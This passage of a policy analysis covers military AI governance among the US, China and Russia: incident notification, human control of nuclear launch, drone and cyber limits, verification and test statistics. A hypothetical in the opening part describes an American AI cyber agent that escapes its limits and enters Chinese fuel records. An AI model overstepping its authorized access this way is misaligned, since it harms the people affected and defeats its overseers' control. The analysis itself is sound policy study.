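Without the message, Chinese commanders would know only that someone working through an American server had read their fuel records. In a quiet month they would probably treat this as spying, remove the intruder and perhaps complain. During the exercise it would look worse, because the records show which ships can sail and the intruder could use the same access to delay deliveries. The commanders might send ships out of port early and break into an American logistics network in return. American officers would then see Chinese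 ships leaving in a hurry and an intrusion they could not explain, and might put their own forces on alert.

The few Americans who knew about the agent could try to explain, but not quickly. A call on the defence ministries' telephone link would need 48 hours' notice, so one requested at hour 6 would not begin until hour 54. An embassy could deliver a note sooner, but might not find a Chinese officer able to judge it.

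The case also shows a gap between the proposals. Elmgren and Koh's channel covers malfunctions and unintended effects across borders, but excludes clearly hostile acts by a state. At hour 6, the Americans would be asking the Chinese to treat the intrusion as an accident before the Chinese had decided whether it was one. A military hotline, or a military section within AIRID, could carry the message before that question was settled.

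### Would a rival believe the message?

A government that had ordered the intrusion could send the same message. How much the Chinese should trust a message depends on how often such messages are false. Suppose half of all intrusions are accidents, and the Americans would report 90 of every 100 accidents but also falsely call 30 of every 100 deliberate intrusions accidents. Then 90 of every 120 messages would be true, so a message would raise the probability that an intrusion was an accident from 50% to 75%. If the Americans lied about every deliberate intrusion, only 90 of every 190 messages would be true, or about 47%, and a message would not reassure the Chinese.

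Lying is less attractive when the victim can check the details of a report. A spy who reports an operation usually loses access to the network, and so has little reason to do it before the defenders notice. A report that arrives before the victim complains therefore deserves more trust than one that arrives afterwards. If only 5 of every 100 deliberate intrusions came with a false report, a report would be true about 95% of the time. Even so, a government could report honestly for years and then lie once, at the start of a war. Careful design cannot remove that danger, because the victim cannot see what the other side's leaders intended.

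Governments might also use the channel to excuse attacks by blaming the software when they are caught. They can already deny cyberattacks without a channel, and by sending a notice they would at least admit that the system was theirs. Both sides could agree that reporting an accident does not cancel responsibility for the damage or limit the victim's response. The yearly review would also make it harder to use the same excuse twice.

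### What would a notice give away, and would anyone answer?

Notices could reveal weaknesses. In the invented case, the Chinese learn that an American agent broke out of its limits and that its supervisors took three hours to notice. A full Chinese reply would tell the Americans how good China's defenders are. Caroline Zier, a former Pentagon official who now works for OpenAI, advises the United States to consider what it can expect to learn in return for what it shares, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Both sides would reveal less if notices were short and left out methods, and if the recipient only had to confirm receipt.

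The temptation to stay silent is harder to deal with. If the Americans believe nobody in China has noticed the agent, reporting it will certainly embarrass them and has no obvious benefit. The argument for reporting is that they can't be sure, and that if China discovered the intrusion weeks later, during a worse crisis, it would look deliberate. That may not persuade an officer whose career is at risk. A voluntary channel will therefore miss some accidents, and neither government will know how many.

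Messages may also go unanswered, as American calls to Beijing did in 1999 and 2001. War on the Rocks suggests that American officials expect a quick reply because of their experience with the Soviet hotline, whereas Beijing sees such messages differently. A written notice helps a little because the recipient can read it without replying, but the sender still won't know whether it reached anyone with authority.

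Elmgren and Koh see signs that the two governments' fears are converging, which would give both a reason to answer each other. Xi has warned of "technological loss of control", and China's national emergency plan of 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. These signs are encouraging for accidents that frighten both governments equally, but less so for an American AI agent in a Chinese military network, because Beijing may see an advantage in leaving Washington to worry.

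Messages are too slow to keep up with two automated systems that react to each other. In the hypothetical case, the Americans needed six hours to find out what had happened and write a few lines. By then, automatic defences on both sides could have exchanged many rounds of attacks.

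## Which military uses of AI could rivals rule out, and could anyone check?

Machines can act faster than governments can exchange messages, so governments have to settle some things in advance, including what machines may not do. A limit works best if both sides can do without what it forbids and each can see whether the other is complying. Hardly any proposal meets both conditions. Rivals could easily promise to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but compliance would be almost impossible to check. Rules for drones at sea would be easier to verify, though governments would be less willing to accept them.

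### Five steps to a nuclear launch

Software can play a part in every step leading to a nuclear launch. Sensors pick up something suspicious, such as the heat of a rocket engine. Officers assess whether it is an attack, and staff prepare options for the leader. The leader gives an order, and crews carry it out. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, leaders may have days or weeks for these steps in some situations, but only minutes if they mean to launch on warning, before the enemy's missiles land.

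Governments have promised human control in different words, which cover different steps:

| Step | US–China statement, 2024 | French and British policy | UN resolution, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Not covered | Covered if "critical" | Covered |
| Assessment | Not covered | Covered if "critical" | Covered |
| Options | Not covered | Covered if "critical" | Covered |
| Order | Covered | Covered | Covered |
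| Execution | Not covered | Covered if "critical" | Covered |

Presidents Biden and Xi spoke only of "the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain promise "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing" such a decision. In its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly includes both promises and demands "human control and oversight" over the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications.

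Suppose a program merges satellite and radar data, puts the probability of an attack at 97%, and ranks three responses for a president, who has six minutes to decide and picks the first. This would keep the 2024 promise, although the program did most of the analysis. The French and British wording would also require people to take part in the earlier steps. But a duty officer who only watches the program might count as "involvement", and each government judges for itself which actions are "critical".

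Banning AI from the early steps would be hard and probably unwise. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* argues that AI could lower the nuclear risk by improving early warning, if militaries use it properly. However, nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack from which a program could learn. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that a system might therefore do well in simulations but fail in a real crisis. It adds that a rival could tamper with the training data, for example to make the system ignore certain threats.

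A narrower limit might allow AI to check a warning of attack but not to be the only basis for one. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) calls for governments to discuss such red lines, for both the type of AI in nuclear systems and the extent of its use. Governments could promise, for instance, that an officer will always see the satellite and radar data separately before any program combines them. This would slow each country's response a little, and a country that fears losing its missiles in a first strike might refuse because it has the least time to spare.

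Once launched, a ballistic missile cannot be recalled, but it lands within about half an hour. Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone, could travel for days, and outsiders do not know whether its commanders could call it back. The United States complained about a Poseidon test during the 2025 UN debate, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested in *AI and International Stability* (2021) that nuclear powers agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. Russia would lose a weapon that it has spent years developing and presents as an answer to American missile defences, so it would probably want limits on those defences in return. The United States would lose only the option of putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed B-21s, new bombers that its air force designed so that they could one day fly without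 a crew.

### What the nuclear powers have promised

The United States, Britain and France made the broader promise in a 2022 paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Biden administration repeated it that October in its review of nuclear policy. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* also says that the American-led political declaration on military AI recommends keeping humans "in the loop" for nuclear decisions. That is true only of the first version, from February 2023. The Biden administration removed the nuclear sentence from the version that other countries endorsed that November.

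| Country | Public position | Vote on the UN resolution, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Broader promise in 2022, narrower one with China in 2024 | Against |
| Britain | Broader promise | Against |
| France | Broader promise | Against |
| China | Narrower promise in 2024 | Abstained |
| Russia | No promise about AI, but its doctrine reserves the decision for the president | Against |

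It is unclear whether the Trump administration stands by the 2022 wording. The Assembly's resolution attributes that wording to France and Britain and mentions the United States only alongside China. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* urged Trump in May 2026 to reaffirm human control. Congress took a step towards putting the policy into law in December 2024, when it declared that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

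Russia's position is harder to interpret because of Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker can launch once leaders have switched the system on, there is evidence of nuclear explosions and contact with the high command is lost. If so, a human still decides, but under extreme pressure and largely on what machines report. None of the promises specifies which human has to be in control.

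The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state supported it. France, Britain and the United States said the text did not reflect the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves before it was discussed at the UN. China abstained for reasons similar to those of the other nuclear powers, according to RSIS.

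So three governments voted against a demand close to their own policy. Their explanation has some support. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, and Switzerland voted in favour but regretted that the text said too little about how AI might reduce the danger of nuclear war. But the Assembly also urged nuclear powers to publish how they put human control into practice, which the three governments may have liked less. RSIS believes the three wanted to avoid setting expectations about their conduct, even in a non-binding text.

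The American delegation's better-known complaint, that the UN was starting down a path towards "a global governance regime", was about a companion resolution on military AI in general. The United States had voted for a similar text a year earlier (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Russia opposed both 2025 resolutions.

The Assembly put the nuclear question on its agenda again for autumn 2026, but it is unclear whether members have voted again. At a separate UN conference, 75 states that support banning nuclear weapons called for full human control over them, ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reported on 5 December. All nine nuclear-armed countries stayed away.

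The day before Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) proposed that all three commit to human control over nuclear use. This would be a new promise for Russia, but it would require little change because Russian doctrine already leaves the decision to the president. Putin might still withhold the promise as leverage, since he has tied progress on nuclear risks to American policy on Ukraine.

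### What counts as human control?

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the United States and China to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy, according to The Straits Times. Their current positions differ widely. Pentagon policy requires that weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which vary with the weapon and the situation. China told UN negotiators in 2022 that an unacceptable autonomous weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention at any stage, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and can evolve beyond what people expect. A weapon must have all five features to meet this definition, so one with an off switch would not be covered.

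A common definition would limit each side's freedom to act. Pentagon lawyers could no longer decide case by case what is appropriate, and China could no longer support a ban while developing nearly any weapon it likes. Russia wants each state to set its own standard and would probably reject a common definition outright. Even the friendly experts of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue wrote separate lists of terms, and the Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* contains only the American list.

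A useful definition of human control would have to specify how much information, time and authority a person needs. Engineers often distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve an action before the machine takes it, from one "on the loop", who can only stop it. But requiring approval doesn't ensure careful review. An officer who approves 120 targets an hour has an average of 30 seconds for each, hardly enough to look at the picture and check it against anything else. The definition could set a minimum time per target, require information from a source independent of the program that proposed it, and protect officers who refuse to approve a target. The minimum would have to vary, because a ship's crew has seconds to stop an incoming missile, while planners can spend hours deciding whether to attack a bridge. A military could also accept lower standards for shooting at missiles than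 for shooting at people.

At UN talks in September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). They found it much harder to agree on limits. Around 100 countries wanted regulation when they met again in Geneva in November, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, as Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports. The meeting works by consensus, so any one of them could block regulation. Members agreed to work towards an accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The great powers are unlikely to rule out autonomous weapons as a class for at least the next two years.

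### Limits on drones and uncrewed ships

In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre proposed narrower measures, including an autonomous incidents agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set rules for how autonomous craft behave near another country's forces. Such rules might keep a drone ship 500 metres from a warship, forbid it to point weapons at other ships, and require its owner to answer a radio call within a minute. CNAS gives a collision between two countries' autonomous drone ships as an example of what the rules should settle.

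The United States would give up some close surveillance, and China would give up some of its means of pressing foreign ships to leave. China has always distrusted such rules because they make American visits safer and so more frequent, and it might refuse for the same reason. But its own drone fleet is growing, and its captains also have to deal with uncrewed American craft, which gives it a new reason to accept. The US Navy may dislike fixed distances as much as it did in 1972. Russia would have to extend the restraint to the Black Sea and the Baltic, where it often uses close passes to intimidate NATO forces.

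The second measure was to mark autonomous craft. Ships already carry lights that show when they are fishing, towing or unable to manoeuvre, and a similar light or radio signal could show that a craft is steering itself. A pilot who noticed it would know not to expect the craft to answer or to sense danger as a human would.

But a rival can also use the mark to identify which craft it can ram or shoot down without killing anyone. An Iranian general said in 2019 that his forces had spared a crewed American aircraft and hit the drone instead. The country with more uncrewed craft in disputed waters therefore has more reason to refuse the mark. Many craft can also switch between remote control and autonomy during a mission, so a mark for autonomy could become wrong. A mark that means only "nobody aboard" would stay correct and reveal less about the software.

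Finally, governments could keep autonomous craft out of certain areas, such as the approaches to naval bases or a strip along a tense border. The United States would probably refuse such a ban around Taiwan, since Admiral Paparo has described plans to fill the strait with uncrewed craft if China invades. China would refuse to let foreigners restrict its forces in waters it claims. The approaches to bases for nuclear missile submarines look more promising, because the owner wants to protect the submarines and the rival should not want to frighten the owner. But a navy that hopes to follow those submarines from port, as the US Navy did in the Cold War, would lose the best place to start.

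These rules mostly concern things that radar or cameras can see. To be checkable in the same way, an exclusion area should cover all uncrewed craft, because outside observers cannot tell which are autonomous. The drawback is that it would also ban harmless remotely piloted drones. Even this simpler rule is difficult to check underwater.

### Limits on cyberattacks

Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans should start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications, or on its strategically important infrastructure. Jiang's similar red lines would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals.

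Sisson's rule leaves a government free to attack as long as a person starts the attack, so neither side has to give up any targets. Each would give up speed and the option of leaving an agent inside a rival's network to strike on its own when an opportunity arises. Both would also have to spend money on keeping their agents within bounds, since an agent that strayed into a power grid would break the rule even if nobody intended it.

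The word "start" is ambiguous. An officer might tell an agent to weaken Chinese air defences, and the agent might decide two days later that the best way is to attack a communications link that also carries nuclear orders. A human would have started the campaign without choosing that target. To prevent this, the rule would have to require human approval for an attack on each protected network. Governments might object that this would slow a wartime operation and that they can't list the protected networks without telling the rival where they are.

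A government could also refuse because accepting any rule about attacks on nuclear command comes close to admitting that it plans them. The United States has long been interested in disabling an enemy's missiles before launch, and would not want to discuss the methods. China and Russia would gain from a full ban on attacking nuclear command if it protected their deterrents from American hackers. But some networks carry both nuclear and conventional orders, so a full ban would also protect ordinary military communications, and the side with better hackers would lose more. Sisson's rule avoids this dispute by allowing attacks that humans order, which makes it easier to accept but much less protective.

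A rule that an officer must approve each network intrusion is the hardest limit to check, because a victim that finds an intruder can see which network it entered but not whether an officer approved the entry. Diplomats therefore have to choose between banning certain targets, which a victim can at least partly check, and requiring an officer's approval, which is less demanding.

### Why it is so hard to check

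Nuclear arms control relied on objects that were large, slow to build and hard to hide, and a government that wanted to cheat had to build them. Satellites could photograph missile silos, and inspectors under New START could choose a missile and count its warheads.

Inspectors may find no visible sign of banned software. A government can hide a forbidden program on an ordinary computer and copy it to a thousand drones minutes after an inspector leaves. In Ukraine, pilots fly some drones for most of the flight, and software takes over near the target, where jamming cuts the radio link. The same drone could run with or without a rule that a person must confirm the target, and the difference might be one line in a settings file.

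The human decision leaves little trace. When an officer presses an "approve" button, the weapon receives a short signal that a program could also send. Nuclear command systems add another difficulty, because an inspector would need largely the same details to confirm human control as an attacker would need to interfere with it.

### Partial remedies

Observers can sometimes rule out human control from behaviour alone. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react even to a simple signal, and far longer to judge a target, so a gun that fires a tenth of a second after a target appears is acting on its own. Similarly, if 500 drones strike separate targets within a minute and their owner has 20 operators, each operator would have had an average of 2.4 seconds per strike. But a slow attack doesn't prove human control, since a programmer can add a delay.

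Decision logs would help outsiders investigate an incident. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that militaries record what the operator saw and did in each attack. A computer turns the record into a short code called a hash, which changes completely if anyone alters the record and reveals nothing about its contents. The military keeps the record but immediately sends the hash to an outside body. If the victim later complains, the military shows the record to that body, whose staff recompute the hash and check that it matches.

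This prevents a government from rewriting the record after an accident, but the government could have recorded a lie to begin with, for example by having a program press the button under an officer's name. It could also fail to record an attack, though the victim would know the attack had happened and could ask for the missing file. Even an honest government might refuse to hand over video that shows how good its sensors are. Rivals could more easily agree to keep the logs than to show them, and keeping them would already give each military better evidence about its own officers.

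Inspections are more useful when control depends on hardware. Suppose a drone cannot fire unless a separate circuit receives a code from an operator's physical key. An inspector could trace the wires and test the circuit without reading the targeting software. The owner could rewire the drone later, but that takes longer than a software update and has to be done one aircraft at a time. Inspectors could also count control stations and trained operators, because a base with 1,000 armed drones and only ten operators could suggest that some drones are meant to fire without an operator's approval.

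Technical proofs are meant to verify the software without exposing it. In remote attestation, a secure chip computes and signs a hash of the program a machine is running, which a rival can compare with the hash of a program both sides have approved. This works for commercial computers, but here the rival would have to trust a chip that its opponent controls. Someone would also have to establish beforehand that the approved program waits for a human. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing why, might one day help with that. They are still slow for large AI models, and they cannot prove that a camera showed the operator a real picture or that the operator looked at it.

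cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from a European policy institute, calls for internationally verifiable commitments on military AI. For most of the limits on who decides, no existing method comes close to providing them. Combining several would still make cheating more expensive. A government would have to fake the logs, build a second set of circuits and keep its operators quiet, and each extra person who knows about the deception could reveal it.

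### Is a promise worth having if nobody can check it?

A government will tend to keep a promise if breaking it brings less than it costs. Let G be the gain from breaking the promise, d the chance of getting caught, P the price of getting caught, and A the expected harm to the government itself from accidents that the forbidden use would cause. Keeping the promise makes sense when

G < (d × P) + A

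For a machine that decides whether to wage nuclear war, G is small, since leaders want that power for themselves. A is enormous, so the promise can hold even if d is zero. For a drone that attacks on its own when the enemy jams its radio, G may be large. If G is 10, A is 2 and P is 40, in invented units, the promise holds only if the government faces at least a 20% chance of getting caught. During a war, P may shrink to almost nothing because the two sides are already fighting.

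Past promises fit this reasonably well. In autumn 1991, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. Both largely did so, although American officials later complained that Russia had not finished. Gorbachev had his own reason to act, since his country was falling apart and he feared losing control of the weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also had no inspections, but the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for almost two decades. Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

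In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for their companies, with mixed results. The security firm FireEye found far fewer Chinese intrusions by mid-2016, but the decline had begun a year before the deal, and in 2018 American officials accused China of breaking it. CNAS counts the deal as part of China's poor record of compliance.

CNAS also expects sceptics to object that an agreement would constrain the United States more than China. The objection has some merit, because American journalists, members of Congress and disgruntled officers can expose a broken promise, while their Chinese and Russian counterparts run much greater risks in doing so. CNAS replies that the United States already has a policy on military AI and would give up little by promising to follow it. This is a good answer for limits that match American policy, such as human control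 over the use of nuclear weapons, but a weak one for new limits on drones around Taiwan.

Even an unverified promise can change what happens inside a military. Lawyers can cite it when they review a weapon, engineers can write it into contracts, and officers can cite it when they object to a new system. These effects depend on how seriously the government takes the promise at home, which outsiders can judge only roughly, from published rules and military purchases.

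An unverified promise can also make an accident more dangerous. Suppose China has promised that a person approves every shot its drones fire, and a faulty drone shoots at an American aircraft. If the Americans believe the promise, they will conclude that a Chinese officer ordered the attack. To correct them, China would have to admit that it had broken its promise or that its safeguards had failed, and do so before the Americans decided how to respond.

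## Which safety practices could militaries settle early?

A promise about drones means little if the drones don't behave as their owners expect. A military can work on making them predictable without waiting for a treaty, mostly through ordinary practices such as testing, training and record-keeping. It is harder to decide how much to settle now, while the three powers are still learning how to use these weapons.

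### Before the boats are built

The case for acting early rests mainly on cost and habit. A shipyard can easily fit a data recorder and a separate stop circuit to a new drone boat. Adding them to 500 finished boats would mean opening every hull, and by then commanders would have written plans that assume the boats have neither. Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International makes a similar point about law in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), urging governments to open negotiations before autonomous weapons "become entrenched in military practice". There may still be time, since activists say that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report.

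The United States has little time to arrange independent testing of its autonomous weapons, because a tester will be harder to add once the posts and budgets of its new Autonomous Warfare Command are settled. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026, as The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports, and the Pentagon wants it to exist by October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that a single task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. The people who judge whether a drone is ready would then also be responsible for getting it into service, which gives them a reason to be lenient. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's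 leaders issued the memo two months after Hegseth's announcement.

The case against early standards is that they may lock in the wrong methods. A standard written in 2019 would probably have required testing image-recognition software on a fixed set of photographs. That test reveals little about a program that plans a whole mission, but suppliers might still be designing products to pass it because their contracts required it. Passing could also give commanders more confidence in a system than the test justifies. The vocabulary is also unsettled. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, though he would update the Pentagon's definitions instead of replacing them.

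The objection applies more to some standards than others. A duty to retest a weapon after an update will still make sense whatever replaces today's software, whereas a list of jamming methods may be out of date within a year. Militaries could settle the duties now and give each number and test method an expiry date.

### Eight practices on one boat

Suppose a navy wants to buy 20 uncrewed patrol boats. Each steers itself, follows foreign ships at a distance and carries a gun that fires only when an operator on shore approves.

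The navy begins by writing down the boat's operating limits, the conditions in which it may work. These might cover wave height, visibility, the number of ships nearby and the quality of the radio link. A commander who sends the boat out in worse conditions then knows that nobody has shown it to be safe in them. Ideally the boat also detects when conditions are outside its limits, and slows down or turns for home.

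The next step is to test the boat against interference. A separate team plays the enemy and tries to make the boat fail, for instance by jamming its radio, feeding it false satellite navigation data or towing a decoy that looks like a warship on radar. The team should not report to the engineers who designed the boat.

A software update that improves the boat's steering in harbours may make it worse at avoiding fishing nets, and the engineers may not notice if they test only the part they changed. They can keep a library of past encounters, especially the ones that went wrong, and test each update on all of them before it goes to sea.

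Operators need to practise with a system that is sometimes wrong. The Patriot crews of 2003 had little practice at spotting false alarms. A trainer could plant a few in each session, such as a trawler that the software labels a missile boat, and record how often the operator catches them. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, replying to Sisson, warns that in many systems the human role has shrunk to a formal approval with little real chance to intervene. Planted errors would show whether this has happened to the navy's operators.

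Decision logs can help convince outsiders after an accident, but the navy's own engineers need them more often. To serve the engineers, the logs should cover the sensor readings and the software version as well as the operator's actions. Sun suggests sorting the recorded errors into those with a known cause, such as a disconnected sensor, and those where the system made an unexpected decision that nobody can yet explain. A growing number of unexplained errors would be a reason to keep the boats in port.

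A navy has to decide what an armed uncrewed boat should do when told to switch off, because a boat that merely stops its engine in a shipping lane creates a new hazard. The boat could disable its gun, hold its position and turn on its warning lights, in that order. It also needs a rule for losing radio contact, since the operator can't send a stop command then. The command must be hard to fake so that an enemy can't use it.

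Lawyers review the boat's legality before the navy buys it, and again if an update gives it a new function. At UN talks in Geneva, Mexico's delegate argued that such reviews are needed to identify the conditions for lawful use in advance, according to a United Nations transcript. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires its members to review new weapons. China and Russia are members. The United States is not, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

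Finally, crews file internal incident reports, including reports of near misses. Near misses are far more common than collisions, so they can reveal a fault earlier, but crews will report them only if they do not expect to be punished. A navy without such reports would also have little to send through an AI incident channel.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the boat has to stay at least 500 metres from other ships, and the navy wants it to fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. Engineers stage one encounter after another and nothing goes wrong. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is

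(1 − p)ⁿ

By convention, statisticians reject any failure rate that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. Setting the expression to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The navy can rule out failure rates above about 1 in 100 after 300 clean trials, and rates above 1 in 1,000 after about 3,000. If the boat fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the navy needs about 4,700 trials in total, with no second failure, to rule out rates above 1 in 1,000.

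At eight staged encounters a day, 3,000 would take 375 days. Ten boats running at once would cut this to less than six weeks, but the formula holds only if the trials are independent. Boats running the same software in the same bay on the same afternoon will tend to succeed or fail together, so ten of them provide much less evidence than ten separate trials. A simulator can run 3,000 encounters overnight, but the bound then applies only to the simulated boat, and the simulated waves may be unrealistic.

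The pass mark also allows regular failures. If each of the 20 boats meets five ships a day, the fleet has 100 encounters daily. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, one boat will come too close to another ship about every ten days.

The bound can be badly wrong when conditions change. The boat might, for example, fail once in 10,000 encounters in clear weather but once in 50 in heavy rain, which clutters its radar. If the navy tests only in clear weather, the boat has a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. But in a sea where it rains heavily during a fifth of all encounters, its overall failure rate would be about 1 in 245, four times the limit. Running a fifth of the trials in heavy rain would produce about 12 failures on average, so the engineers would almost certainly find the problem.

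The formula works only if failures are random, and an enemy can cause them on purpose. Suppose a certain false satellite signal always makes the boat turn the wrong way. Ordinary trials don't include that signal, so the boat passes. An enemy who discovers it can make the boat fail at will, and the 1-in-1,000 figure no longer applies. Testers can do better by recording how long a skilled team needs to find such a trick, what equipment it needs, and whether the boat then does something harmless. This doesn't produce a single percentage, which may be why officials find the trial count more attractive.

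Software updates also weaken the evidence. Strictly, the trial count returns to zero whenever the software changes, so a navy that updates its boats every month can never complete 3,000 live trials on one version. It has to rely on the library of old encounters, judgement about what the change could affect, and a smaller number of new trials at sea.

### Comparing methods without comparing results

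The 3/n rule is in textbooks, so an American officer gives nothing away by discussing it with a Chinese one. The number of failures is sensitive, as are the conditions that caused them. Colin Kahl, also replying to Sisson, proposes that the two countries exchange principles of testing and documented processes, "not code". For the patrol boat, the division could look like this:

| Practice | What the navy could tell a rival | What it would keep secret |
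|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | Which conditions it sets limits for | The limits themselves |
| Interference tests | How it keeps the attacking team independent | Which attacks worked |
| Retesting | Which changes lead to a new test | What it changed |
| Operator training | How it plants false alarms | The operators' scores |
| Decision logs | Which events it records | The recordings |
| Counting trials | How it chooses conditions and defines a failure | The number of failures |

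American and Chinese engineers could each write a test plan for the same civilian boat, then run both plans and see which faults each plan missed. Kahl also suggests that the two militaries notify each other of drone swarm exercises and afterwards share what they learned about safety.

Even the practices in the left-hand column carry some risk of helping a rival, whose navy may lack a good way to organise tests. Chinese experts also disagree about how fast to go. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao Qian supports joint discussions of how to evaluate AI and test its safety, while Sun wants the two countries to deepen their existing agreement on principles before they start substantive military talks or technical cooperation. Governments could avoid the dispute by publishing their methods, as the Pentagon has already done with its main rules on autonomous weapons.

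### What each military requires of itself

Those rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. They cover most of the practices on the patrol boat. Testers must show that an autonomous weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and engineers must test it again after changes. Operators need training and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Some weapons need approval from senior officials both before development and before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this in urgent cases. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

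In the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, by contrast, Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. He wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and set up a board that can waive internal requirements not fixed by law. In 30 days, the patrol boat's engineers could stage 240 encounters, enough to rule out only failure rates above 1 in 80. Testers can question a chatbot much faster than they can stage encounters at sea, so the deadline is more realistic for the software Hegseth had in mind, but it leaves little time to study how officers use that software.

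Trump ordered an update to the directive in June 2026, to be finished within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Xinhua report that relays The Washington Post (谭, 2026).

In a letter of 19 October, the leaders of the new command's planning team promised that competitions, exercises and combat would decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, and that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports. The advantage of combat over a test range is that a real enemy is trying to interfere. But a drone that performs well in a war may still behave badly near a Chinese destroyer in peacetime, when the aim is to avoid a fight. If combat is the main test, some faults will also show up only when they kill the wrong people.

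China has published principles rather than procedures. In a position paper for the weapons convention in December 2021, its government urged countries to keep weapons under human control, make sure people can halt them at any time, train operators, and avoid immature technology that could have serious consequences. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control repeated the call for human control. The Chinese military has general rules on testing equipment, which Xi Jinping approved in 2022, but outsiders have seen no public equivalent of Directive 3000.09, so they can't tell whether China tests its drones less than the United States does.

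Russia has told other governments that its armed forces adopted a concept for weapons with AI in 2022, but it has released few details. In a paper for the Geneva expert group that year, Russian diplomats listed ways to keep control of an autonomous weapon, including limits on its targets, area and time of use, testing in realistic conditions, and a means of deactivating it. These measures overlap a good deal with the American directive. Russia has objected to international rules on such practices, but it has not disputed that the practices are sensible.

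### Which declarations have the three powers accepted?

The Netherlands began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, in The Hague in February 2023. There the Biden administration introduced its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Since then the three powers have had many chances to endorse common practices:

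| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Wrote it | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Not invited |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2024 | For | For | Against |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | Against | Did not oppose | Against |
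| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2026 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Weapons convention, November 2026 | Wanted a non-binding text | Open to a protocol | Opposed negotiations |

The Political Declaration comes closest to a list of safety practices. The final version, from November 2023, has ten measures, including legal reviews, well-defined uses, testing throughout a system's life, training against automation bias, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed the declaration, most of them American allies and partners. It is not binding, and no outside body checks whether they comply. The endorsing states met in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups, but the work lost its main sponsor when Biden left office.

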